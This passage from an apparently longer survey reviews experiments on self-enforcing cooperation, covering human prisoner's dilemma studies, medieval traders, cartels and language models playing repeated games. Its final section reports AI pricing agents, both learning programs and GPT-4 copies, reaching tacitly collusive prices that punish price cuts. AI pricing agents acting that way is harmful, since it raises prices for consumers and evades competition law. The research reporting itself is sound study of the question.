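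Cooperation was much more common where the payoffs and δ made it self-enforcing. In the seventh game, 49 per cent of subjects opened by cooperating in those conditions, compared with 14 per cent where δ was below the threshold. About half of the subjects still opened by defecting when a self-enforcing agreement was available.

The threshold assumes that each party is sure the other will cooperate. A subject facing a stranger has no such assurance. Suppose agent A, in the game with payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, thinks that B plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. If B plays grim trigger, A earns (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) more by playing it too than by always defecting. If B always defects, A earns 1 less, because it loses the first round. Cooperating pays on average if

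p ≥ (1 − δ) / (3δ − 1).

| δ | Smallest p at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.594 | 52% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

At the threshold of 0.5, A has reason to cooperate only if it is certain that B will too. The pair with δ = 0.594 meets the threshold, but each would still need to think the other slightly more likely than not to cooperate. Economists call cooperation "risk dominant" when it is the better choice for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the other side will cooperate, which here requires a δ of at least 0.6.

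The stricter condition, that cooperation be risk dominant, predicts behavior better. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation could enforce itself but was not risk dominant, subjects cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. Where it was risk dominant, 56 per cent opened with cooperation in the seventh game and 63 per cent in the fifteenth. But under three sets of payoffs that all made cooperation risk dominant at a δ of 0.875, the opening cooperation rates in the seventh game were 86, 35 and 30 per cent. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, writing after the survey was published, still call it unclear what exactly determines cooperation in these experiments.

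Luck explains some of the variation. A subject whose last partner opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner, who was usually a different person. A subject whose last game ran for 15 rounds was about 6 points more likely to cooperate than one whose last game ran for five, even though δ was the same. Two groups that start with similar beliefs can therefore end up with very different rates of cooperation if members of one group meet a few more defectors early on.

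The calculation of p applies to AI agents as much as to people, since it uses only payoffs and beliefs. It gives operators a reason to publish evidence of how their agents behave, because a partner with better information will take the risk at a lower δ. The findings about learning are harder to apply to AI agents, because δ had little effect on subjects until they had played several games. An agent that starts every session without memory is always playing its first game, unless its training or notes supply the experience.

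### How cooperation unravels with practice

Games with a known last round test the unraveling argument directly. Earlier experiments disagreed about whether people learn to defect sooner as they repeat these games. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed data from five of these studies, with 340 subjects, and then ran a new experiment to find out why the results differed.

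Students at New York University played prisoner's dilemma games of four or eight rounds and knew the length in advance. Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points a round, and mutual defection earned 39. In an easy version, a lone defector got 63 and the other player 22. In a hard version, they got 87 and 5. Each student played a single version and length 20 or 30 times, changing partners after every game. Backward induction predicts defection in every round for all four combinations of version and length.

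The second column below gives the lowest probability of facing a grim-trigger partner at which playing grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting.

| Game | Smallest p | Round 1 cooperation, games 1–15 | Round 1 cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
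| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

In the hard four-round game, even students certain of meeting grim trigger would earn 204 points whether they cooperated or defected throughout. Embrey and colleagues chose the two middle games so that cooperation would require the same belief about the partner in each, although one has twice as many rounds to reason back through. Students opened with cooperation about equally often in both. Longer games therefore seem to encourage cooperation mainly because players can gain more from it, rather than because they get lost in the backward reasoning.

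The earlier studies disagreed because subjects learned two things that had opposite effects on cooperation. At first, many subjects switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settled on a simple plan: cooperate until a chosen round as long as the partner did, then defect for the rest of the game. The share of play that fitted such a plan rose from 60 per cent in the first game to 85 per cent in the last. This made early defections less common, so cooperation could rise at the start of a game even while it was collapsing at the end. Subjects also learned to defect sooner. Once pairs had established cooperation in the easy eight-round game, the most common round for the first defection became about one round earlier for every ten games played.

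Each step is small because the best reply to a partner who will defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6. To see where the process would lead, Embrey and colleagues estimated how each subject learned and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation stayed above 80 per cent for a very long time, though it was still falling. In the other three games, it soon dropped below 10 per cent. When the simulation gave the subjects from the easy eight-round game the hard payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 games. The speed of unraveling therefore seems to depend more on payoffs than on differences between people. Removing the most cooperative subjects sped it up only a little, which gives modest support to the theory of Kreps and colleagues that a few committed cooperators can keep everyone else cooperating.

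Cooperation between AI agents might unravel much faster. An agent could work out the argument for defecting from the rules without any practice, or learn from thousands of games that its copies had played. The students' slow progress is therefore weak evidence that a deal with a known last day would survive between AI agents. The effect of the payoffs should carry over, since a long project with a small temptation at each step gives any party more reason to wait before defecting.

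### Punishment and motive

People punish defection, but often in ways that differ from the theory. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most play when subjects can see each other's moves. Tit-for-tat is popular even though its threat is not always credible. After one defection, two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting, so a patient player would do better not to retaliate.

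Many subjects become more forgiving when they see only noisy evidence. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, each choice had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed by a random error. Strategies that overlook a first bad result, or return to cooperation after punishing, accounted for 47 per cent of play without errors and 74 per cent with them. Subjects still cooperated at rates similar to or above what Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect without the noise. But in a study by Aoyagi and Fréchette, where subjects shared one noisy signal of their joint conduct, cooperation and earnings fell as the noise increased.

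Another experiment by Embrey and colleagues bears on whether parties would call off a costly punishment. Pairs worked on a joint project and learned only whether it succeeded. They could propose and agree on plans, but the plans weren't binding. In one version, the researchers added a medium level of effort, chosen so that in theory high effort would no longer survive renegotiation but medium effort would. Subjects rarely chose medium effort, but they used short punishments more often where the theory favored them. The prospect of renegotiation therefore affected how they punished more than how much they cooperated.

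The experiments suggest that kindness matters less than one might expect, which is important because cooperation driven by kindness would be a poor guide to software. Reuben and Suetens let subjects choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Subjects defected more often in the last round, and few cooperated in it even when they knew their partner was cooperating. Dreber and colleagues found that people who gave more money to strangers in a separate task also cooperated more when cooperation could not enforce itself. When it could, generosity made no difference, and most subjects said their main aim was to earn the most points over the long run.

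The survey found no robust link with gender, attitude to risk or measured patience either. The result for patience is less surprising than it looks, because the experiments last only an hour or two and the random draw, rather than the subject's temperament, determines δ. Intelligence may be an exception. Proto and colleagues sorted subjects by IQ score and had each group play among themselves. When δ was high, the groups began alike, but the higher-scoring group learned to cooperate with experience. When δ was lower, they found no such difference. This is one study of people within the ordinary human range of intelligence, so it is weak evidence about AI agents far more capable than we are.

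These findings make laboratory experiments a fairer comparison for AI agents than everyday business. The subjects were strangers with no shared history, and most cooperated because it was profitable. Unlike them, an AI agent has no fixed stake in the money. Its training and instructions determine what it counts as a gain, so two agents with the same stated payoffs may have different incentives.

### Markets that split into pairs

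Subjects in these experiments could not choose their partners. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004), they could. Some subjects acted as firms and offered wages, while a larger number acted as workers and chose how much effort to supply. The experimenters enforced the agreed effort in one version but not in another, where a worker could take the wage and do as little as possible.

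When agreements were enforceable, firms made most of their offers publicly, most trades were one-off, and neither side cared whom it dealt with. Without enforcement, firms made most of their offers privately to particular workers, and the two sides shared the gains equally. Firms ended the relationship after poor work, and this threat strongly increased effort. Brown and colleagues compare the resulting market to a set of islands, each occupied by one pair of traders.

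A generous wage gives the worker something to lose, and Klein and Leffler made the same argument about the premium a seller earns above its costs. The threat is greater when there are more workers than jobs, because a worker who loses its firm may not find another. The successful pairs had high wages and high effort from the start rather than building up to them, perhaps because a firm lost little in one bad period and could leave at once.

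Such pairs can form only if a firm can recognise the worker it dealt with last time. Brown and colleagues ran a version in which participants received new identification numbers every period, and long-term relationships could not form. An AI agent that can change its name freely puts its partners in the same position. It is less certain that agents would also split the gains equally, because people often reject offers they consider unfair and agents might not. A firm run by an agent that ignores fairness might offer a worker just enough to make cheating unprofitable. That would still enforce the agreement, but it would leave less margin if the agent misjudged the worker's alternatives.

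### Merchants, rose growers and cartels

Outside the laboratory, traders who seldom go to court usually could, like the manufacturers in Macaulay's study. Field studies therefore have to show that the traders kept their agreements because of their relationship and not the threat of a lawsuit.

The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh century whose letters survived in a synagogue in Cairo. They sent goods around the Mediterranean to agents who could easily lie about the price at which they sold them. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the traders solved this problem by hiring only one another and refusing to hire anyone who had cheated a member. For example, when an agent in Jerusalem was accused of embezzlement, traders elsewhere stopped dealing with him. Greif also found that a trader could withhold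 money from a known cheat without losing his own good name. A reputation system needs this rule to distinguish people who punish cheats from the cheats themselves.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argued from the same letters that the traders also used courts and legal agreements, and that the letters offer little support for collective punishment by a closed group. Greif replied in *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?* that many of the legal actions they cited did not involve agents in long-distance trade, and that courts played a marginal role in that trade. The surviving letters are a small and accidental sample, so neither side can count how often cheats escaped punishment.

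Even on Greif's reading, the traders had advantages that AI agents lack. They shared a religion, many were related, and a trader who lost his standing lost part of his social life as well as his trade. Agents could share records faster and more completely than the traders did by letter, but if Edwards and Ogilvie are right, those records might work well only where a court can also enforce agreements.

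Kenya's rose exporters allow a more direct measurement. They sell either through auctions in the Netherlands, where anyone can sell at the going price, or directly to foreign buyers, under understandings that no court will readily enforce. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, used the auction price, which rises at predictable times of year, to estimate what these relationships are worth. If an exporter could make an extra $1,000 by diverting a week's roses to the auction but delivers them to its regular buyer instead, it must value the relationship at $1,000 or more. This method compares temptation with future dealings, as the theory requires, without a guess about δ. Macchiavello and Morjaria found that the value of the relationship limited how much the parties traded, and that older relationships were worth more.

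Macchiavello and Morjaria then studied a disruption that the exporters had not caused. Violence after Kenya's election at the end of 2007 kept many workers away from farms in some regions but not in others, so the affected exporters had to choose which buyers to supply. The exporters favored relationships of middling age over both new and very old ones. Because the oldest relationships were the most valuable, the researchers conclude that exporters were also protecting a reputation for reliability. A new relationship is not yet worth much, and an old buyer already knows the exporter well enough to forgive a missed delivery.

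Operators of AI agents could use the same measurement. An operator that logged the outside offers its agent turned down would have a lower bound on how much the agent values each partner. The lesson about reputation is harder to apply to AI agents. A buyer that saw a grower deliver through a crisis learned something lasting about the people who ran the farm, but an operator may replace an agent's model the next day.

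Cartels come closest to having no court at all, since their agreements are illegal. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed many studies and put the average life of a cartel at about five years, though many collapse within a year and others last for decades. Cheating destroyed some, but the greater difficulties were new competitors and the need to revise the agreement when market conditions changed. This fits Fearon's argument that bargaining over terms can be harder than enforcing them.

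In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow studied international cartels that the authorities had caught. Cartels were less likely to fall apart if they had arranged in advance for members to compensate one another when sales departed from the plan, and more likely to fall apart if they retaliated. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, since cartels in trouble have more occasion to retaliate, but the pattern suggests that a grim threat works less well than a way to settle differences. Duration also depended on the firms' own discount rates, while general interest rates had no clear effect. A firm that urgently needs cash has a lower δ than its partners suppose, and the same would be true of an AI agent whose operator runs short of money.

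Both studies have a bias that is hard to remove. Researchers mostly learn about cartels that left records or that the authorities discovered, so they miss those that stayed hidden and many that failed before anyone noticed. Human cartels also end for reasons that may not apply to software. An executive may confess to avoid prison, or a company may report its partners in return for leniency. An AI agent can't be sent to prison, but its operator can, and the operator may have a complete log of what the agent agreed to.

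## Experiments with pairs of AI agents that deal repeatedly

Researchers can have a language model play the same kind of game that Dal Bó's subjects played. A program describes the payoffs in words, lists what both sides did in earlier rounds and prompts the model for its next move, then adds the result to the history and repeats the process. The model plays for points instead of money, and the researcher can run thousands of games cheaply.

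In these experiments, some models cooperate less when another round becomes less likely, as the theory predicts. Others react more to how the rules describe the game's ending than to the probability of another round, and a few defect almost regardless of either.

### Changing the chance of another round

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the same payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0 as the exchange of data for tests. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round. The researchers told the models this probability, showed them the match history and instructed them to maximise their total score. Most of the other players were scripts, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

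For a model that follows the instruction, δ is the chance of another round. Steady cooperation can be self-enforcing in this game if δ is at least 0.5, so it is possible at 0.9 and 0.75 but not at 0.25. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
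| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when the match was most likely to end, which is when the theory gives the least reason to cooperate. One of its written explanations mentioned the 75 per cent chance that the match would end, but gave building trust for later rounds as the reason to cooperate. Strategies that scored above average gained copies after each phase of the tournament. When the chance of ending was 75 per cent, GPT-4o mini had no copies left by the third phase, and Gemini held 16 of the 24 places by the fifth.

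Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as some strategies spread, so small differences in the table mean little. The collapse of Gemini's cooperation is too large to dismiss for these reasons. But the tournaments used only three values of δ, so they can't show where between 0.25 and 0.75 Gemini changed its behavior, or whether that point was near the threshold.

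The models also wrote a short reason for every move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of these reasons. At a 25 per cent chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 63 per cent of the moves where its reason mentioned how long the match might last, and in 82 per cent of the others. At a 10 per cent chance, the figures were almost the same, 87 and 85 per cent. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning helps to determine the choice, but a model already inclined to defect could mention the short future as a justification.

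### Reacting to the type of ending

A model may also respond to the mere mention of an uncertain ending. Zheng and colleagues recreated Dal Bó's comparison of random and known endings by having four copies each of six models play against one another. Simulated dice rolls decided the random endings. Mutual cooperation paid 65 points, mutual defection paid 35, and a lone defector got 100 while its partner got 10. With these payoffs, steady cooperation can be self-enforcing if δ is at least 35/65, or about 0.54.

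| Ending | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, known | 10% | 16% | 38% | 22% | 0% |
| Dice, δ = 0 | 9% | 33% | 100% | 31% | 3% |
| Dice, δ = 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 100% | 48% | 9% |
| Dice, δ = 0.75 | 38% | 38% | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| Four rounds, known | 21% | 24% | 31% | 47% | 3% |

A dice game with a δ of 0 always ends after one round, so it is the same game as a single known round. People treated the two alike, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 12 of its 32 choices when the researchers announced one round and in all 32 when they described the same game as a dice game. On average, the models cooperated twice as often in the dice version. When δ rose from 0.5 to 0.75, which takes the game across the threshold, people cooperated more, but the models' average cooperation rate did not change.

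OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, hardly ever cooperated. This may have been a good reply to the partners they had, although it looks like a failure to see the value of future rounds, since at a δ of 0.75 cooperation pays for a player who thinks there is at least a 31 per cent chance of facing grim trigger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 99 per cent of the time in a group where two models almost always defected, so it almost certainly kept cooperating with partners that defected against it. A selfish player has no reason to cooperate with a partner that does this.

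Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a similar response to the type of ending in a group game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so a contributor loses 0.6 per token while the players as a group gain 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each gets 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps its tokens while the others contribute everything gets 44, so full contribution can again be self-enforcing if δ is at least 0.5.

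Teo tested versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest version, once trained to follow instructions, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a known number of rounds. The smaller versions contributed the same either way. When Teo explicitly pointed out the last round, the largest model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the settings that control how random its answers are. Teo concludes that the model associates uncertain endings with cooperation but does not reason backward from a specific last round.

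The same model did respond to what others contributed. When Teo told it the group's average, it raised its own contribution by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token in that average, which is within the range for people who cooperate conditionally. Over ten rounds, however, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' stayed flat or rose. The draft is by an independent researcher and covers one family of fairly small models. Larger models behave quite differently in the last round.

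### What models do in the last round

In April 2026, Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers, which made 826,990 decisions in all. Ten of his 38 games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, measured cooperation. The program told the models the total number of rounds and which round they were in. It replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with arbitrary letters.

The models played similarly in games of coordination and competition but very differently in games of cooperation. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5 per cent of rounds and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5 per cent. For comparison, Affonso cites an average of about 37 per cent for people playing a single prisoner's dilemma.

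Part of this range comes from the experiment's design. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another, themselves and scripts. The nine most advanced, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only scripts, and each met every script once per game. In the cooperation games, 72 per cent of the moves that Claude Opus 4.6 had to answer were cooperative, compared with 50 per cent for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of this difference comes from the models themselves, because a cooperative model draws more cooperation from its partners. The two models' overall cooperation rates differ by 32 percentage points, but their measured responses imply a gap of about 12 points if both had met partners who cooperated half the time. The result for GPT-5 Nano does not depend on its partners, because it cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even after a partner had cooperated.

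The next table shows how often five of the models cooperated at the start and near the end of ten-round games, and how they responded to a partner's previous move.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
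| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 Nano defected from the start. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round 9 but in none in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in round 10 as in round 9, in 41 of 72 games (57 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way). It did not cooperate more often mainly because many of the scripts defected and it defected in return. People cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds, according to the studies that Affonso cites. Students with practice in the experiment by Embrey and colleagues did so in only 3 or 4 per cent.

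Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player builds a reputation for cooperating and then exploits it. But Gemini 3 Pro was playing against scripts, so there is a simpler explanation that doesn't involve reputation. Against tit-for-tat, a player that defects only in round 10 earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, while one that defects from round 9 earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30. The best reply is therefore to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect.

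The experiment can't show whether cooperation between two copies of Gemini 3 Pro would unravel, because a tit-for-tat script never defects in anticipation of its partner's defection. Gemini 3 Flash, which did play other models and itself, also kept cooperating until the last round, when its cooperation fell sharply. That is some evidence against rapid unraveling, although Affonso's figures combine its games against all kinds of partner.

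### Whether some models value cooperation for itself

Affonso thinks Claude Opus 4.6 and similar models treat cooperation as a goal in its own right, perhaps because of how Anthropic trains them. Their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. He concedes that his design can't rule out the possibility that these models are just not inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate. He also says he can't identify the effect of training from his data.

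The two explanations predict different behavior once an operator has something to gain. A model that values keeping its word should still keep it when its operator asks it to maximise profit, or at least give up some profit to do so. A model that merely hasn't considered the last round could change its behavior as soon as its instructions drew attention to that round. Affonso describes his prompts as giving the rules, the history and a question, with no separate instructions about whose interests to pursue. He had planned versions with different goals, stories and personalities but did not run them at scale.

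The models were probably able to reason their way to defecting in round 10, since that takes only one step and they all did fairly well in other games that require several. But the results of Zheng and colleagues are evidence against a settled preference for cooperation, at least in older Claude models. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet valued cooperation for its own sake, it should have cooperated equally often in a single round whether or not the researchers mentioned dice. Instead, it cooperated far more when they did, as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cooperated 63 per cent of the time in the dice version and 25 per cent in the other.

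Affonso's data might help settle the question. In his four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gains 1, 2, 3 or 4 points by defecting in the last round. A model that valued keeping its word at 2.5 points would cooperate when defecting gained it 1 or 2 points and defect when it gained 3 or 4. A model that ignored the ending would cooperate as often in round 10 as in round 9 in every version, and so would one that valued keeping its word at more than 4 points. The test could therefore confirm a limited preference for keeping one's word, but not an absolute one. The published last-round figures combine the four versions with other games, but the full data are public.

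Whichever explanation is right, the behavior is conditional, since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in only 4.5 per cent of cases after a partner defected. It therefore resembles the committed partner that sustains cooperation in the theory of Kreps and colleagues. A selfish agent that knew it was facing such a model for ten rounds would cooperate nine times and then defect. The model would earn 27, which is less than its partner's 32 but far more than the 10 it would get if both defected in every round. Its willingness to cooperate in the last round would therefore benefit it, as long as its partners knew that it also retaliated.

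### Whether the models punish enough

In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros matched three language models with only two scripted strategies and measured how often each model cooperated after each possible result of the previous round. These rates can be used to estimate how much a partner would earn per round, over a long match, by always defecting or always cooperating.

| Model | Cooperates again after being cheated | Partner that always defects earns | Partner that always cooperates earns |
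|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 3.06 | 2.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 1.94 | 2.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 1.57 | 2.86 |

Claude 3 Haiku forgave so readily that an opponent would have scored slightly higher by defecting in every round than by cooperating. This holds even for an opponent that puts more weight on later rounds, because constant defection scores higher from the first round onward. The model still did reasonably well in the tournament, where no opponent defected constantly. GPT-4o mini forgave nearly half the time but seldom returned to cooperation after both sides had defected, which made constant defection score worse than cooperation in a long match. These estimates assume that each model's choice depends only on the previous round.

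The newer models that Affonso tested were much less forgiving, so a partner that kept cheating would gain little from most of the cooperative ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B departed from the usual pattern and rewarded cheating, cooperating in 22 per cent of cases after a partner defected but only 14 per cent after a partner cooperated.

Affonso also separates models that resemble tit-for-tat, including Claude Opus 4.6, from "grudge-holders" that resemble grim trigger, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated after only 0.3 per cent of a partner's defections. The two strategies differ only once a partner that has defected starts cooperating again. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after 84 per cent of a partner's cooperative moves, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The lower rate may reflect lasting grudges or more defection in general. The difference between the strategies matters for real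 agreements, where an agent may mistake a good batch for a careless one. Affonso's programs reported every move correctly, so they did not test the effect of such mistakes.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested models of 7 to 12 billion parameters against scripts that either took an unfair share of the gains or were generous. Models tuned mainly to follow instructions often failed to retaliate against the unfair scripts. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to pursue immediate gains, which undermined cooperation that would have benefited them later.

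Jung and colleagues treat the failure to retaliate as a weakness. It would be one against a partner that can learn, because retaliation may persuade that partner to behave better. But unfair scripts like theirs tie the two players' scores together, so a player raises its own score by cooperating more. If the script will never change, a model that is only trying to maximize its score has little reason to retaliate. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a model would treat a partner that never adapts than of whether its threats could sustain an agreement.

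### What the experimenters' prompts supply

The discount factor δ depends partly on patience, which these experiments often supply in the instructions. Jung and colleagues added a brief reminder to maximise the total payoff across all rounds, and several reasoning models then cooperated more with partners that cooperated. This suggests that the models could already reciprocate but gave later rounds too little weight. It doesn't show that they are patient without such a reminder. An operator may therefore be able to change its agent's patience with one sentence that the agent's partners never see.

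Payne and Alloui-Cros similarly told their models to maximise their total score, which gives every round equal weight apart from the chance that the match will end. Zheng and colleagues told theirs that they were undergraduates at a Californian university, taking part in a paid study. That makes the comparison with Dal Bó's subjects closer, but the models may have imitated how a student would answer. An agent buying software for a company would have different instructions and might behave differently.

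Experiments also need to tell models how the game will end if they score the models' play against a theory that assumes the models know this. If a researcher stops a game after ten rounds without having announced the number, cooperation in round 10 isn't evidence that a model ignored the ending, because the model couldn't have known about it. Affonso avoided this problem by telling the models the total number of rounds and the current round. Payne and Alloui-Cros had an unannounced limit of 30 rounds, but it affected fewer than one match in 20 even when the chance of ending after each round was lowest, so it can't explain their results.

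The models may also know the standard answers, since their training data includes literature on the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs 3, 5, 1 and 0 appear throughout. Affonso's arbitrary letters did not hide the game, since the models' explanations still used words such as "cooperate" and "defect". Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory helps little when the chance of ending varies and the opponents are unfamiliar. But a model could remember that a short future favors defection without being able to work out how short it must be.

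A better test would vary both the payoffs and the chance of another round. At a δ of 0.7, cooperation can enforce itself if a lone defector gets 5, but not if it gets 9, because the threshold then rises to 0.75. A model that calculates should change its behavior between the two games, while one that relies on the general lesson should behave the same in both. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance of another round but not the payoffs. Affonso varied the payoffs but always announced the number of rounds.

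The newest models in these experiments were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, and the results give little basis for predicting how they would behave. Among the advanced models that Affonso tested, last-round cooperation ranged from 0 to 59 per cent, and it differed by 27 percentage points between two successive versions of Claude Sonnet.

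## Price agreements between pricing agents

Two firms that sell similar products can both earn more by keeping their prices high, but each can earn more still by undercutting the other. A deal to hold prices up therefore has the same structure as the exchange of data for tests. Most legal systems forbid such deals, so their courts won't enforce them. This makes pricing software a good test of whether AI agents can sustain an agreement on their own. Real firms also face this temptation, and researchers can calculate the competitive price.

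Sellers can keep prices high without discussing them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) write in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that economists call this tacit collusion, and that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements. They add that economists count high prices as collusion only when each firm keeps its price up because it would lose more from the others' response than it would gain by undercutting them. Tacit collusion in this sense is an unspoken, self-enforcing agreement.

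### Learning programs that punished price cuts

Calvano and colleagues built their sellers with Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates one entry after every round. Two sellers with a discount factor δ of 0.95 chose simultaneously from 15 prices, and each remembered only the pair of prices from the previous round. They chose at random at first and experimented less over time. They had no information about the market and no instruction to collude.

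Each unit cost the sellers 1, and customers could buy either product or neither. If both sellers charged about 1.47, the competitive price, neither could gain in a single round by changing its price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92. After the programs had settled down, their profits were 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

To find out what was keeping prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round and then let it choose again. The rival cut its own price in the next round. When both had been charging 1.78, for instance, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered that program's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per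 cent of cases.

This punishment resembles the short penance that suits agents who make mistakes. Grim trigger never appeared, because the programs tried random prices, and under grim trigger the first random price would have ended cooperation.

Programs with no memory, which can't punish anyone, earned little more than competitive profits. Lowering the discount factor δ to 0.35 cut the profit gain from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. Grim trigger can sustain the full monopoly price in this market only if δ is at least about 0.4, so the programs lost most of their extra profit near the theoretical threshold.

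The programs learned very slowly, however. With typical settings, they took about 850,000 rounds to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need almost a century to complete that many rounds.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach prices above the competitive level without this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same market for 300 rounds. Each copy received both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and it wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed each copy to seek the highest long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, retaliation or that the rival was a program. By the last 50 rounds, prices were well above the competitive level.

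The researchers tried two wordings of the instructions. One told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other pointed out that a seller usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to the monopoly level. When agents with different wordings competed, the one with the second wording set lower prices and earned more.

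The agents' notes contain some evidence about why they kept prices up. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned finished games to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount.

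The researchers also measured how the agents responded to each other's prices. With the first wording, an agent whose rival had charged 0.10 less in the last round charged about 0.01 less, and about half of any change carried over to the round after. The researchers describe this as consistent with reward and punishment. The direction of the response fits that description, but the response looks too weak to deter cheating. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80, which earns each of them 32.7 per round for every 100 potential customers. A seller that cuts its price to 1.61 for one round earns 36.4, a gain of 3.7. At the measured rate, its rival's response would reduce its later earnings by only about 2 in total. The agents may respond more sharply to large cuts than to the small changes that make up most of the data, or they may avoid undercutting because they predict a price war that would not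 happen.

The results vary between models. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 charged an average of 1.79 with the first wording. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. That model priced above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the first wording and 29 per cent with the second.

Fish and colleagues also told agents with the second wording that earlier profit is always better than later profit. Prices hardly changed, averaging 1.685 compared with 1.689. This is consistent with the theory, because two sellers in this market using grim trigger can hold a price of 1.69 if δ is at least about 0.16. An agent can prefer earlier profit and still have a δ far above that. A proper test of the theory has to lower δ below this threshold.

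Agents also cooperate more readily when someone tells them how. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro compete over quantities and over shares of a resource. Agents told to consider only the current round reached the competitive outcome. They reached the best joint outcome when the prompt included suggestions to signal cooperation, match a cooperative partner and punish a selfish one. With more than two agents, they fell short of that outcome if they could see only the total of everyone's actions, which doesn't reveal who cheated. Agents can also collude by dividing a market instead of agreeing on a price, as sellers of several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

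### Partners with different patience, data or software

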